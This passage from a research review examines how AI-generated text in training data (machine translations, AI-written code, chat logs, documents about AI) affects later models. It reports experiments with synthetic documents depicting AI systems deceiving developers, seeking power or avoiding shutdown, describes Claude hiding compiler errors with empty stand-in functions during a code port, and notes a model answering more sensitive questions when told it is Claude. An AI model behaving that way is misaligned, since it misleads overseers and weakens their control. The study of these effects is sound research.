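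Detecting machine translation directly is also hard. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 could tell human from machine translations without seeing the original. In Swahili and Afrikaans, the models identified between 14% and 46% of the machine translations. They recognised 73% to 83% of the human ones, but a program that almost always answers "human" would also score well on human text. On one set of Swahili sentences, GPT-5 labelled 25% of the human translations as machine-made, but only 14% of the machine translations. At these rates, deleting everything GPT-5 flagged from a corpus with equal numbers of both would raise the machine-translated share from 50% to 53%.

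Trained classifiers did well on translation systems and domains they had seen in training, but missed many more machine translations from new systems or in new domains. Detection was considerably better on passages of up to 300 tokens than on single sentences. The prompted models had more trouble spotting better translations, so filters built on them would tend to delete clumsy translations and keep fluent ones. That may be acceptable to a corpus builder who cares about grammar, but it makes the remaining machine text harder to measure.

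### Inherited errors and the supply of new text

MIT Technology Review describes a loop in which people use translation tools to publish articles in languages they don't speak, and developers then train new models on those articles. The new models repeat the same mistakes in their translations. Kevin Scannell, who builds software for endangered languages, told the magazine that models learn these languages only from the text they are given, without grammar books or dictionaries.

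There is good evidence that the articles exist and that developers have relied heavily on Wikipedia. The claim that these articles make translation tools worse, or keep them bad, rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. Thompson and colleagues note that machine translation improved dramatically over the decade in which much of this text accumulated. Some languages may still have improved little. Errors could also be hard to see in test scores. Huang and colleagues warn that scores on a translation benchmark may become inflated if language models influence the Wikipedia text behind it.

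*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* uses the theory of model collapse to argue that synthetic text increases the amount of data a learner needs to improve. In its linear model, cutting the learner's error tenfold takes ten times as much data when all the data are real, and a hundred times as much when 10% are synthetic. Greenlandic doesn't have that much more text, though English might. The calculation comes from a simplified theory, and the paper doesn't test it on any language. The paper also points out that collecting real text is expensive, which may push small communities towards the synthetic text that causes the problem.

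A shortage of human text is also a reason to use machines, provided that people check the results. *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) describes a project at the National Library of Wales to add 1,000 biographies to the Welsh Wikipedia, which has 29 active editors, compared with nearly 39,000 for the English edition. Dates, birthplaces and lists of films came from Wikidata, a database that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. ChatGPT supplied only a summary of 100 to 150 words, based on the English article. Its Welsh was sometimes poor when it summarised directly into Welsh, but much better when it summarised in English first and then translated.

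Evans proofread every summary. He found very few factual mistakes and nothing invented, but almost all of the 1,000 texts needed small corrections to the Welsh. ChatGPT frequently translated "silent films" as *ffilmau tawel*, or "quiet films". A later model could easily learn an error that recurs across a whole batch, but the repetition also made it easy to correct in every article at once. Welsh editors then reviewed a sample and found inconsistent terms and more grammatical errors, which the library fixed before publishing the rest.

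The project aims partly to produce more Welsh text for training AI. The new biographies raise the local density of AI-generated text in Welsh as much as unchecked ones would, but the corrections bring them closer to what a Welsh writer would produce, and the density matters only for the differences that remain. Evans ran the project himself and reports no independent measure of the articles' quality. He says the work took a fraction of the time needed to write them from scratch. Someone fluent in Welsh still had to read every text, and Greenlandic Wikipedia had one active administrator to do the equivalent checking.

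### Models trained on translated text

Several teams have deliberately trained models on machine-translated text. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. All of its Swahili and Welsh training text was machine-translated. The model still scored higher in both languages than every model they compared it with, including some twice its size. It averaged 44.4% in Swahili, against 40.6% for a model built for African languages, and 38.7% in Welsh, against 37.1% for one built for British languages.

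The comparison shows that a high density of translated text can be much better than a shortage of text. It doesn't show that translations are as good as the same quantity of native writing, because that much native writing doesn't exist in Welsh. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and reading, and many were adapted from English tests. A model could do well on them and still write Welsh that sounds translated.

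The source language of the translation also matters. *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) reports that a model trained on synthetic text translated from Hindi did about as well as one trained on clean English text, but a model trained on text translated from Gujarati did significantly worse.

In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) come closest to varying the share of machine-translated text in one language's training data. They trained models with 124 to 774 million parameters on Indonesian or Tamil, using only native text, only text translated from English, or translated text followed by a smaller amount of native text. One test measured how often a model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for the largest models.

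| Training text | Indonesian: translated share | Indonesian: score | Tamil: translated share | Tamil: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native only | 0% | 57.4% | 0% | 70.9% |
| Translated, then native | 74% | 54.5% | 66% | 72.8% |
| Translated only | 100% | 49.7% | 100% | 62.8% |

Translated text alone left the Indonesian model no better than guessing, which fits the worry about inherited errors. Adding a modest amount of native text recovered most of the lost performance, and in Tamil the combination did slightly better than native text alone while using half as much native text. The Tamil result is surprising because the translations were very poor. The system that produced them scored 4.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Small differences in the table may be noise, since the medium-sized Tamil model trained on native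 text scored 8 points below both the smaller and larger models.

Velasco and Roque also found that, among models trained on equal amounts of native text, those first trained on translations were better at predicting new native text. In Indonesian, the translated share rose from zero to 74% while the native text stayed at 1 billion tokens. If only the share of machine text mattered, adding translations should have made the model worse. It seems that the model learned a good deal about Indonesian from the translations that it could not learn from a billion native tokens, and that training on native text then corrected some of the translations' faults. The benefit was smaller for tasks that depend on culture, such as recognising toxic comments, which needed more native text.

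The order of training may explain part of this result. Training ended with native text, which could overwrite patterns learned from the translations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the two are mixed throughout training. Web crawls mix the two kinds of text, and a developer who wanted to save the native text for last would first have to identify it.

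## AI-written code and repeated templates

Many training corpora include source code, which a model can easily distinguish from prose. Syntax, file names and lists of imported libraries also divide code into much narrower contexts, such as Python test files or the settings for one kind of web server. Unlike prose, code can be run, so people can remove some of its faults before a later model learns from them.

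Most measurements of AI-written code come from GitHub, where developers keep each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and their full history. Developers change a repository through commits, each a saved batch of edits with a short message. Researchers either run a classifier on the code or count the labels that AI tools leave on commits.

### A classifier for Python functions

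Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether a single Python function was written by AI or a human. Their human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. One language model then described each function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description, so the human and AI-written functions had similar purposes. In tests on unseen functions, the classifier scored an AI-written function above a human-written one 96% of the time.

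The analysis covered 5 million functions from 31 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by about 160,000 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The figures for Russia and China were 15% and 12%, according to heise online's *AI in software dev*. American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

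These percentages describe new functions in open-source Python projects, so the share across all existing Python code was lower. They also predate the spread of coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files, runs commands and revises its own work.

### Labels that coding agents leave

Many coding agents sign their commits, for example with a line that names Claude as co-author, but signed commits are still a small minority in established projects. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.8 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026 in 1,226 repositories that were at least five years old. Five agents had signed 6.0% of the commits, and those signed commits contained 5.5% of the changed lines. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that the labelled share rose from 0.5% in August 2025 to 5.3% in July 2026 in the repositories behind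 the most widely used software packages. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives a share of roughly 5% for all public commits on GitHub in March 2026.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found signs of coding agents in 72% of GitHub projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Among projects with such signs, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% for new projects and 10% for older ones. The sample of new projects probably overrepresents heavy users of agents, because a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within months to be included.

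Labels miss a lot of AI-written code because developers can switch them off and some tools never add them. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code. A search for its account name alone found 3.3% of these. OpenAI's Codex hardly appeared in commits, but it had the most pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) of any agent in a separate count. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, found agent labels on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests in December 2026.

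Horikawa and colleagues tested whether classifiers could find agents' commits after the signatures had been removed. Only a third of the commits that the best classifier flagged were agents' commits, and it relied mostly on the commit message. In the median repository, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long, compared with 10 for people's. When the classifier used only the changed code and compared commits of similar size, it did little better than chance.

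That result casts some doubt on the 29% figure. Daniotti et al. trained their classifier on functions written from scratch by a model, whereas real commits mix generated and edited code. They report somewhat lower accuracy on code from real chatbot conversations. But some of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues counted as human surely contain unsigned AI code, so their classifiers may be more accurate than they appear. The gap between 29% and 6% also has an ordinary explanation, which is that developers usually don't label code they paste from a chatbot or accept from an autocomplete tool.

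### Languages and owners

The survey of critical packages breaks down its figures by registry, the public catalogue from which developers install packages in a given language. The figures cover the year to 29 July 2026.

| Registry | Main language | Labelled commits |
|---|---|---|
| NuGet | C# | 6.8% |
| npm | JavaScript | 3.7% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 3.6% |
| PyPI | Python | 2.6% |
| Cargo | Rust | 2.0% |
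| Maven | Java | 1.6% |

NuGet's lead comes almost entirely from Microsoft, whose repositories supplied 95.6% of its labelled commits. Without them, the share falls to 0.9%, the lowest of the six registries. Across all six, a hundred repositories accounted for 85% of the labelled commits, and most active repositories had none.

Rust is near the bottom of the table, yet it is common in new projects that use agents. Robbes and colleagues found it in 10.5% of them, about twice the rate in older projects with agents, while Java's rate was 3.1% in the older projects and 0.7% in the new ones. They suggest that Rust suits agents because its compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, checks code strictly and gives detailed feedback. Training data drawn mainly from established Rust packages would therefore contain much less AI-written Rust than data drawn from recent repositories.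 As with the egg websites, a single owner can have a large effect on the counts. One developer created more repositories with signs of agents during the study than Microsoft did.

### Boilerplate

Boilerplate is code that recurs nearly unchanged across projects, such as configuration files, the outer structure of tests, setup files, and wrappers that pass requests to another program's interface. AI probably writes a larger share of boilerplate than of other code. Boilerplate is tedious to write by hand, but a developer can ask for it in one sentence. Models have been trained on thousands of examples, and mistakes often show up as soon as someone starts the program.

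No published study appears to have measured the AI-written share of boilerplate separately, and the indirect evidence conflicts. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that, in most of the repositories it examined, more than 70% of the code that a detector flagged as AI-generated had a near-copy elsewhere in the same repository. This is consistent with models writing much of the repetitive code. But a detector may also flag human-written code because it is repetitive, much as Open Pangram seems to react to web page templates.

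Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found the opposite pattern. They searched for code whose comments credit a tool such as ChatGPT, and matched each piece with human code of similar size from the same repository, written before the repository's first declared use of AI. Duplicated lines made up 14% of the AI-written code and 28% of the human code. Their sample may contain little boilerplate, since a developer is more likely to credit ChatGPT above an unusual function than in a settings file. Horikawa and colleagues found that agents and people change similar types of file, with at most negligible differences, but file type doesn't separate routine code from original code, since a Python file can contain either tests or an original algorithm.

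One kind of template did spread with coding agents. Projects keep instructions for these agents in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The share of critical repositories with such a file grew from 0.07% in March 2025 to 6.2% in July 2026. People write some of these files themselves, so counting them doesn't show how much of their text is AI-generated.

Even a very high density of AI-generated text in boilerplate might have little effect on later models if a person would have written the same ten lines. AI-generated text matters more where a template leaves room for choice, such as which library to install, which version to request, or whether to switch on a security check. Removing near-duplicates from the training data would also reduce the number of copies a model is trained on.

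### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Until May 2026, it consisted mostly of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes having Claude translate the Zig code into Rust, with about 64 copies of the model working at once. The translation took 11 days, and the final change added just over a million lines. Sumner wrote the instructions, watched for problems and read parts of the result.

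Estimating the local density here requires no label or classifier, because practically all the new Rust code was machine text when Sumner merged it. A crawler would have collected a mainly human-designed Zig program in April and an AI-written Rust program with the same name and purpose in late May.

Like a machine translation into Welsh, the port keeps the structure of the original, because Sumner asked for Rust that looked like the old Zig code. About 27,000 of its 780,000 lines were inside "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler relaxes some of its checks on memory. Sumner expects that number to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more usual Rust style. A later model could learn to write Zig-like Rust from the port, though one repository is a small part of all public Rust code.

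### Habits that a later model could inherit

A preference for certain libraries is the simplest case. If 40% of human-written programs for some task use a particular library, 80% of AI-written ones do, and 29% of all the programs are AI-written, then the library appears in about 52% of them. A later model that matched this training text would suggest the library that often. Daniotti et al. found that moving from no AI use to the American average was associated with individual developers using 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, and the result hardly changed when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries. The study didn't test whether developers become more alike as a group, which could still happen if models suggest the same few libraries to all of them.

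Outdated function calls could persist in a similar way. When a library's makers replace a function, a model trained before the change may keep using the old one. Its code then enters repositories dated after the change, so a later model trains on recent examples of the outdated call. Models also sometimes import packages that don't exist. The main danger, as with the nonexistent mortgage product, is an invented name that many AI-written programs repeat, because no human-written code uses it. Mao and colleagues compared AI-written and human code on 77 measures, but didn't count outdated calls or invented packages.

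They did measure security, using CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of fault. It raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. By their breakdown of alert types, roughly two-thirds of that difference comes from unused variables and unreachable code, which are usually untidy rather than dangerous. High-risk alerts were equally common in both, at about 0.5 per thousand lines. On this evidence, a higher density of AI-written code wouldn't make a later model's code less secure on average.

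The results varied by language, with high-risk alerts more common in AI-written C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby but less common in AI-written C++, Java and Python. AI-written code also had relatively more error-handling faults, such as detecting a problem and then ignoring it. A later model could learn to reproduce these faults even if the total number of alerts fell. These results come from code that developers chose to keep and credit to a tool, mostly ChatGPT, by the end of 2025, so they may not hold for the output of newer agents.

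### Selection by running the code

The strongest reason to expect less damage in code than in prose is that a computer can reject bad code. A false sentence about mortgages looks like a true one, while a program with a missing bracket won't compile. Developers can also write tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. If a fraction *e* of AI-written functions is faulty, and tests catch a fraction *c* of the faulty ones, the faulty fraction among those that pass is

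*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

If 20% of functions are faulty and tests catch 90% of those, only 2.4% of the functions that pass are faulty. Much of this selection happens before publication, because developers usually run code before they commit it. This may help explain why Mao and colleagues found only small structural differences between AI-written and human code.

Bun's port was an unusually thorough case. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude hid some of them by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions for the models reviewing the code. Once the program compiled, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days. Before the merge, the code passed the whole test suite of more than a million checks on every supported system.

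The team still found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. In one, Claude had copied a line almost word for word, but Rust deletes that kind of line from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in the developers' test version and broke for some users. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Few projects have a comparable test suite, and a corpus builder may collect code that nobody has run.

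Selection also doesn't change how common a habit is if the habit has no effect on whether code passes. If 30% of AI-written functions load a library they don't need, and these pass as often as the rest, then 30% of the functions that pass will also load one. The same holds for wordy comments, which were more common in the AI-written code that Mao and colleagues studied, and for security holes that the tests don't cover. Some problems appear only later. AI-written code was no less stable than human code in its first week, but developers changed it more often over the following 30 to 90 days.

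When a model invents a package name, installation normally fails straight away because no package with that name exists. But anyone can register an unused name in a public registry, including an attacker who has noticed that models keep suggesting it. The installation then succeeds, the tests may pass, and the program runs the attacker's code.

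## Text about AI assistants

Text about AI and AI-generated text overlap only in part. Some text is both, such as a pasted chat log in which the assistant's reply includes "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". But people also write about AI, as when a journalist reports on chatbots, and AI also generates text on other subjects, such as the thousands of automated posts about eggs.

A later model could learn different things from each kind of text. Novels and news reports about AI describe how AI systems behave, or how people fear they will. The egg posts can pass on a chatbot's style and its mistakes about eggs. A chat log can pass on stock phrases and even a name, which the model could associate with a user questioning an assistant.

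No published study appears to have measured how much writing about AI is AI-generated. The closest figure is 16.1%, for science and technology articles in the newspaper survey by Russell and colleagues, but that category is much broader than AI. Measuring this would also be difficult because people who write about chatbots often quote them, and a detector might flag an article for its quotations.

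### Stock phrases in four corpora

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often assistants' stock phrases occur in two pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets. The Pile, with 383 billion tokens, was collected before chat logs were widely available. Dolma 1.7, a later corpus with 2.6 trillion tokens, contains some chat logs. One post-training dataset consists of example dialogues, and the other consists of paired answers, one of which the model should learn to prefer. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

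| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Example dialogues | Paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "As an AI language model" appears about 9,500 times as often per token in the example dialogues as in Dolma. The total counts are much closer, at roughly 1,740 in the dialogues and 730 in Dolma, because the dialogues contain only about 0.65 billion tokens. These totals were calculated by multiplying each rate by the size of its corpus.

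Šekrst then tested versions of Olmo 2, a model with about a billion parameters, saved throughout pretraining and after each stage of post-training. One test measured the probability of different words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". The probability of "feelings" was 0.13% at the end of pretraining, after four trillion tokens, and 24.6% after training on the example dialogues. This contradicted Šekrst's prediction that a pretraining corpus containing chat logs would teach the model to continue with "feelings".

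The dialogues contain only two or three times as many occurrences of the phrase, so a document count can hardly explain an almost 200-fold rise. Density explains it better, but the comparison doesn't isolate density, because the dialogues also came last and had a distinctive format. Dolma 1.7 is also only a stand-in for Olmo 2's actual pretraining text.

At the end of pretraining, the model gave 96% of the probability to "access". Šekrst attributes this to ordinary English, where people write about lacking access far more often than about lacking feelings. However, chatbots also often tell users that they don't have access to something, as the table shows. The base model may therefore have learned a phrase from chatbots, though not the one Šekrst was looking for.

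The base model could also speak as an AI when the prompt called for it. Šekrst asked it about inner life in five ways, including directly and within a story about a chatbot. The story accounted for 74% of the passages in which the base model described itself as an AI. When asked directly, the model did so only 0.8% of the time. This would be expected if the model had learned to produce a rare kind of text in a narrow context. Lines such as "I am an AI" are a tiny part of Dolma, but they are presumably common in its stories and reports about talking machines.

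Post-training made the model answer as an AI assistant by default, but only in the chat format. The post-trained model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its answers. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the figure fell to 5.2%, not far above the base model's 1.8%.

The phrase counts limit how much raw web text can explain, at least for small models and for corpora of this age. A corpus built mainly from 2026 crawls could contain many more chat logs, and Šekrst didn't count phrases in such a corpus.

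### Four models trained on different text about AI

An assistant's behaviour may depend on text that contains none of these phrases. Tice and colleagues, whose experiment with documents depicting AI systems came up earlier, pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with longer and better documents. There were four main versions:

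- **Unfiltered.** The corpus kept its natural amount of writing about AI.
- **Filtered.** A list of keywords flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The researchers replaced it with repeats of other documents.
- **Misaligned documents added.** About 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions.
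- **Aligned documents added.** About 1% consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' official specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action usually offers an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 questions, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 matching documents of each type, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The other 1,503 had none.

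Each version then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents. A model that guessed at random would choose it 50% of the time.

| Version | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
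|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a base model somewhat more likely to choose it. But the filter also removed a lot of other text, because Tice and colleagues preferred flagging too much to missing something. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

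The aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering, and most of it survived post-training. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the base model, and post-training reversed it. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving systems chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

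Each version was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The questions are also simple compared with the long tasks that current assistants carry out. The aligned documents did not prevent all four versions from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations.

### What share the added documents made up

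The 5 billion tokens of documents added during pretraining were 1% of the corpus. The keyword filter flagged 9.30% of 500 billion tokens, or 46.5 billion, so the added documents made up about a tenth of the text about AI:

5 / (46.5 + 5) = 9.7%

If only half of the flagged text was really about AI, their share would be 18%. The share would be much higher in a narrower category, such as text about an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. Nobody has counted how much of the web text was of this kind.

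Suppose that the model simply matches the mixture of behaviour in one context. If *s* is the share of the added documents in that context, then

predicted rate = (1 − *s*) × 45% + *s* × rate in the added documents

The rate is 0% in the added aligned documents and 100% in the added misaligned ones. The table applies the formula to contexts of four sizes, the two smallest of which are hypothetical.

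| Context | Existing tokens | Added share | Prediction, aligned documents | Prediction, misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 500 billion | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| All flagged text | 46.5 billion | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| A tenth of flagged text | 4.65 billion | 52% | 22% | 73% |
| A hundredth of flagged text | 0.465 billion | 91% | 4% | 95% |
| **Measured** | | | **9%** | **51%** |

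The result for the aligned documents fits a share of 80%, which implies a narrow context with about 1.25 billion existing tokens. The result for the misaligned documents fits a share of 11%, which implies a context of about 41 billion tokens, close to all the flagged text. The two sets of documents were the same size and covered the same questions, so a simple density rule has to use the same context for both, and no single context fits both results. Someone who knew only one result could pick a context to match it, which is the problem of choosing the context again.

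Another comparison supports the idea that the context that matters for the aligned documents is narrow. Tice and colleagues also added these documents to the filtered corpus, where they made up nearly all the text about AI instead of about a tenth. The rate of misaligned choices was 4%, compared with 9% when the rest of the text about AI remained. A difference this small makes sense if the aligned documents already dominated the context that mattered in the unfiltered corpus.

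Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a kind and steadfast AI companion. This worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, possibly because the stories depicted good AI systems but rarely put them in situations like those in the test. Other possible reasons the researchers give include that much of the fiction is scenery and plot, or that models of this size can't generalise from a friendly companion to a decision about shutdown.

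The relevant context must be broader than a single scenario, though, because the aligned documents also worked on questions that had no matching documents. It may be something like "an AI system decides whether to obey its developers", which would cover both sets of questions.

### Why the misaligned documents had less effect

Tice and colleagues found that misaligned documents had a somewhat larger effect when added at the end of training. When they added about 500 million tokens of these documents only during midtraining, the base model chose misaligned actions 67% of the time. When they instead added the same amount during an extra billion tokens of training at the end, the rate was 74%.

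The version at 51% had seen the same documents in midtraining as the version at 67%, plus another 5 billion tokens of such documents before that. It behaved better despite training on about eleven times as much text about misbehaving AI. If corpus-wide share, document count or local density determined behavior, it should have behaved worse. The researchers have no clear explanation, and report that an error in the set-up is not an obvious explanation either. This version's rate of misbehavior dropped substantially near the beginning of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed.

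Post-training also did not reverse the effect of adding the documents late. The two versions trained this way still chose misaligned actions about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The improvement after post-training therefore seems to depend on early exposure, and these results do not establish that text about misbehaving AI is harmless.

Adding documents in midtraining also narrows the gap between the effects of aligned and misaligned documents, but doesn't close it. By the formula above, the added documents had the effect expected if they made up 87% of the relevant context when they were aligned, and 41% when they were misaligned.

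One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the aligned documents are consistent with much of the rest of the corpus. Parents' advice, office rules and novels generally treat honesty as better than deceit, so if a model shares information between contexts, text unrelated to AI also pushes it toward the aligned choice. Misaligned documents would have to outweigh that effect. The filtered model's score is consistent with this explanation, since it chose the aligned action 69% of the time after training on very little text about AI, but the experiment didn't test the explanation directly.

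The test format may also obscure part of the effect. A model with no preference scores 50%, so the 51% might reflect confusion about how an AI system behaves as much as a learned preference for misconduct. The late versions, which scored 67% and 74%, clearly learned a preference.

### Models that give another model's name

Some assistants tell users that a different company made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek, and four named Anthropic; some named more than one company.

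In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly. One prompt casts the user as a detective in a low-budget film who must point at the organisation that made the model. If a model avoided the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. The share of conversations in which a model plainly gave a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%, and the wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

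*Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (RedUSERS, 2026) reports that the researchers Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim asked seven models who they were. Most gave their own names, but Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, said it was Claude 4 times out of 10. From 20 July 2026, it no longer did so.

Web text is one possible cause of models misidentifying themselves. When a developer collects training text for a new model, the web contains little or nothing about that model but a great deal about older assistants. If most of the text answering a question as specific as "Who made you?" comes from ChatGPT, a base model will probably give ChatGPT's answer. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, also found that without a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), the newest Claude and OpenAI models could identify their family but not their version. Variengien suggests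 that the models' descriptions of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

Web text could also explain why models from leading companies get confused about their identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials.

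Another explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. If those answers include the other model's name, the new model can learn it directly. Distillation should also leave traces in style, and there is some evidence that it does. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could tell which company's model had written a single text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. They usually attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude and those from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT.

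A resemblance in style is stronger evidence of distillation than a name, since a model could learn a name from a handful of web pages. But it isn't proof, because a model could also pick up some of Claude's style from Claude's text on the web. Desai and colleagues say only that distillation may be the reason for the resemblance. Berczi and Kim likewise found Kimi's behaviour consistent with the use of several other models in its development, but found no proof that Moonshot had distilled any particular one.

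The prompts can also produce wrong names. A model asked to complete a detective story may guess, naturally enough, a famous company. Krishna and Jain tried to separate plain statements from guesses and role play, but they left the final judgement to another language model, and their own checks found that it made this distinction inconsistently. They describe their results as correlational. In ordinary use, the system prompt often includes the model's name, so most users never see the mistakes that appear in tests without a system prompt.

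Changes between versions suggest that developers can quickly correct a model that gives the wrong name. In Krishna and Jain's tests, plain misidentification fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Post-training is a more plausible cause than changes in the web, which are unlikely to have been large enough between successive versions. Kimi K3's sudden improvement in July looks like a correction on Moonshot's servers. A model that gives the right name may therefore still have learned a great deal from another model's text.

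The name a model is given can also change other behaviour. When Berczi and Kim told GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that it was Claude, the share of politically or otherwise sensitive questions it answered fully rose from 17% to 85%. The same instruction made little difference to Kimi and Qwen. For GLM, at least, the name "Claude" seems to act as a separate context, and text by or about Claude could affect GLM's answers more under that name than under its own.

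Finding out where a model got a wrong name for itself would require tracing the name as Šekrst traced stock phrases. A researcher would count the names that assistants give themselves in the pretraining text, question the base model, and repeat the questions after each stage of post-training. This works only if the developer publishes the training text and the intermediate versions of the model, as Olmo's developers do.

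## Experiments that vary how much of a context is altered

Tice and colleagues added one fixed amount of text about AI systems to most of their corpora, so their results are little evidence about the effect of other amounts. Other researchers have varied the amount of altered text, which is text where they deliberately inserted a false statement, a habit or bad behaviour. Such an experiment can change the number of altered documents, their share of the training set, or their density within one context. To find out which matters, a researcher has to change one and hold the others fixed, but most published experiments change at least two together.

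### Training sets that contain only the tested facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of existing models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the name of the rubber object hockey players hit. Each fact had a correct answer (puck) and a plausible wrong one (ball). The statements imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic prose. The researchers made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements false and then questioned the models.

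The models gave the wrong answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, in 27% to 33% of cases at 50%, and in more than 55% at 90% and 100%. Typically another 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous. If we assume 30% were ambiguous and exclude them, wrong answers make up 7% to 13% of the rest when 10% of the statements were false, 39% to 47% at 50%, and at least 79% at 90% and 100%. These figures are fairly close to the fractions of false statements, as we would expect if models match the density of their training text. The change was less smooth during training, when models often kept one preference for a long time and then switched abruptly.

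But the training set contained only these statements, so local density and corpus-wide share were equal, and the number of false statements rose with them. The experiment is good evidence that proportions matter, but it can't separate the effect of local density from that of corpus-wide share.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The models were trained from scratch, so earlier knowledge could not affect the result. When half the solutions followed one consistent false rule, the models split their probability almost evenly between the correct and false versions. When 60% were false, the models gave the false version a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, they did so in 90%. A version with a modest majority in the training text can therefore receive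 the higher probability in a larger majority of pairs. This resembles the earlier example, where the most common answer changed at a density of 60%.

Random errors had less effect than consistent ones. In one test, Krestnikov paired each correct solution with four different random errors. Only 20% of the solutions were correct, but a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 36% of the probability. If this holds for larger models, a niche where one model repeats the same mistakes would mislead a successor more than a niche where many models make different ones. These training sets also contained only the tested problems, so they don't separate density from share either.

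### Holding the count or the share fixed

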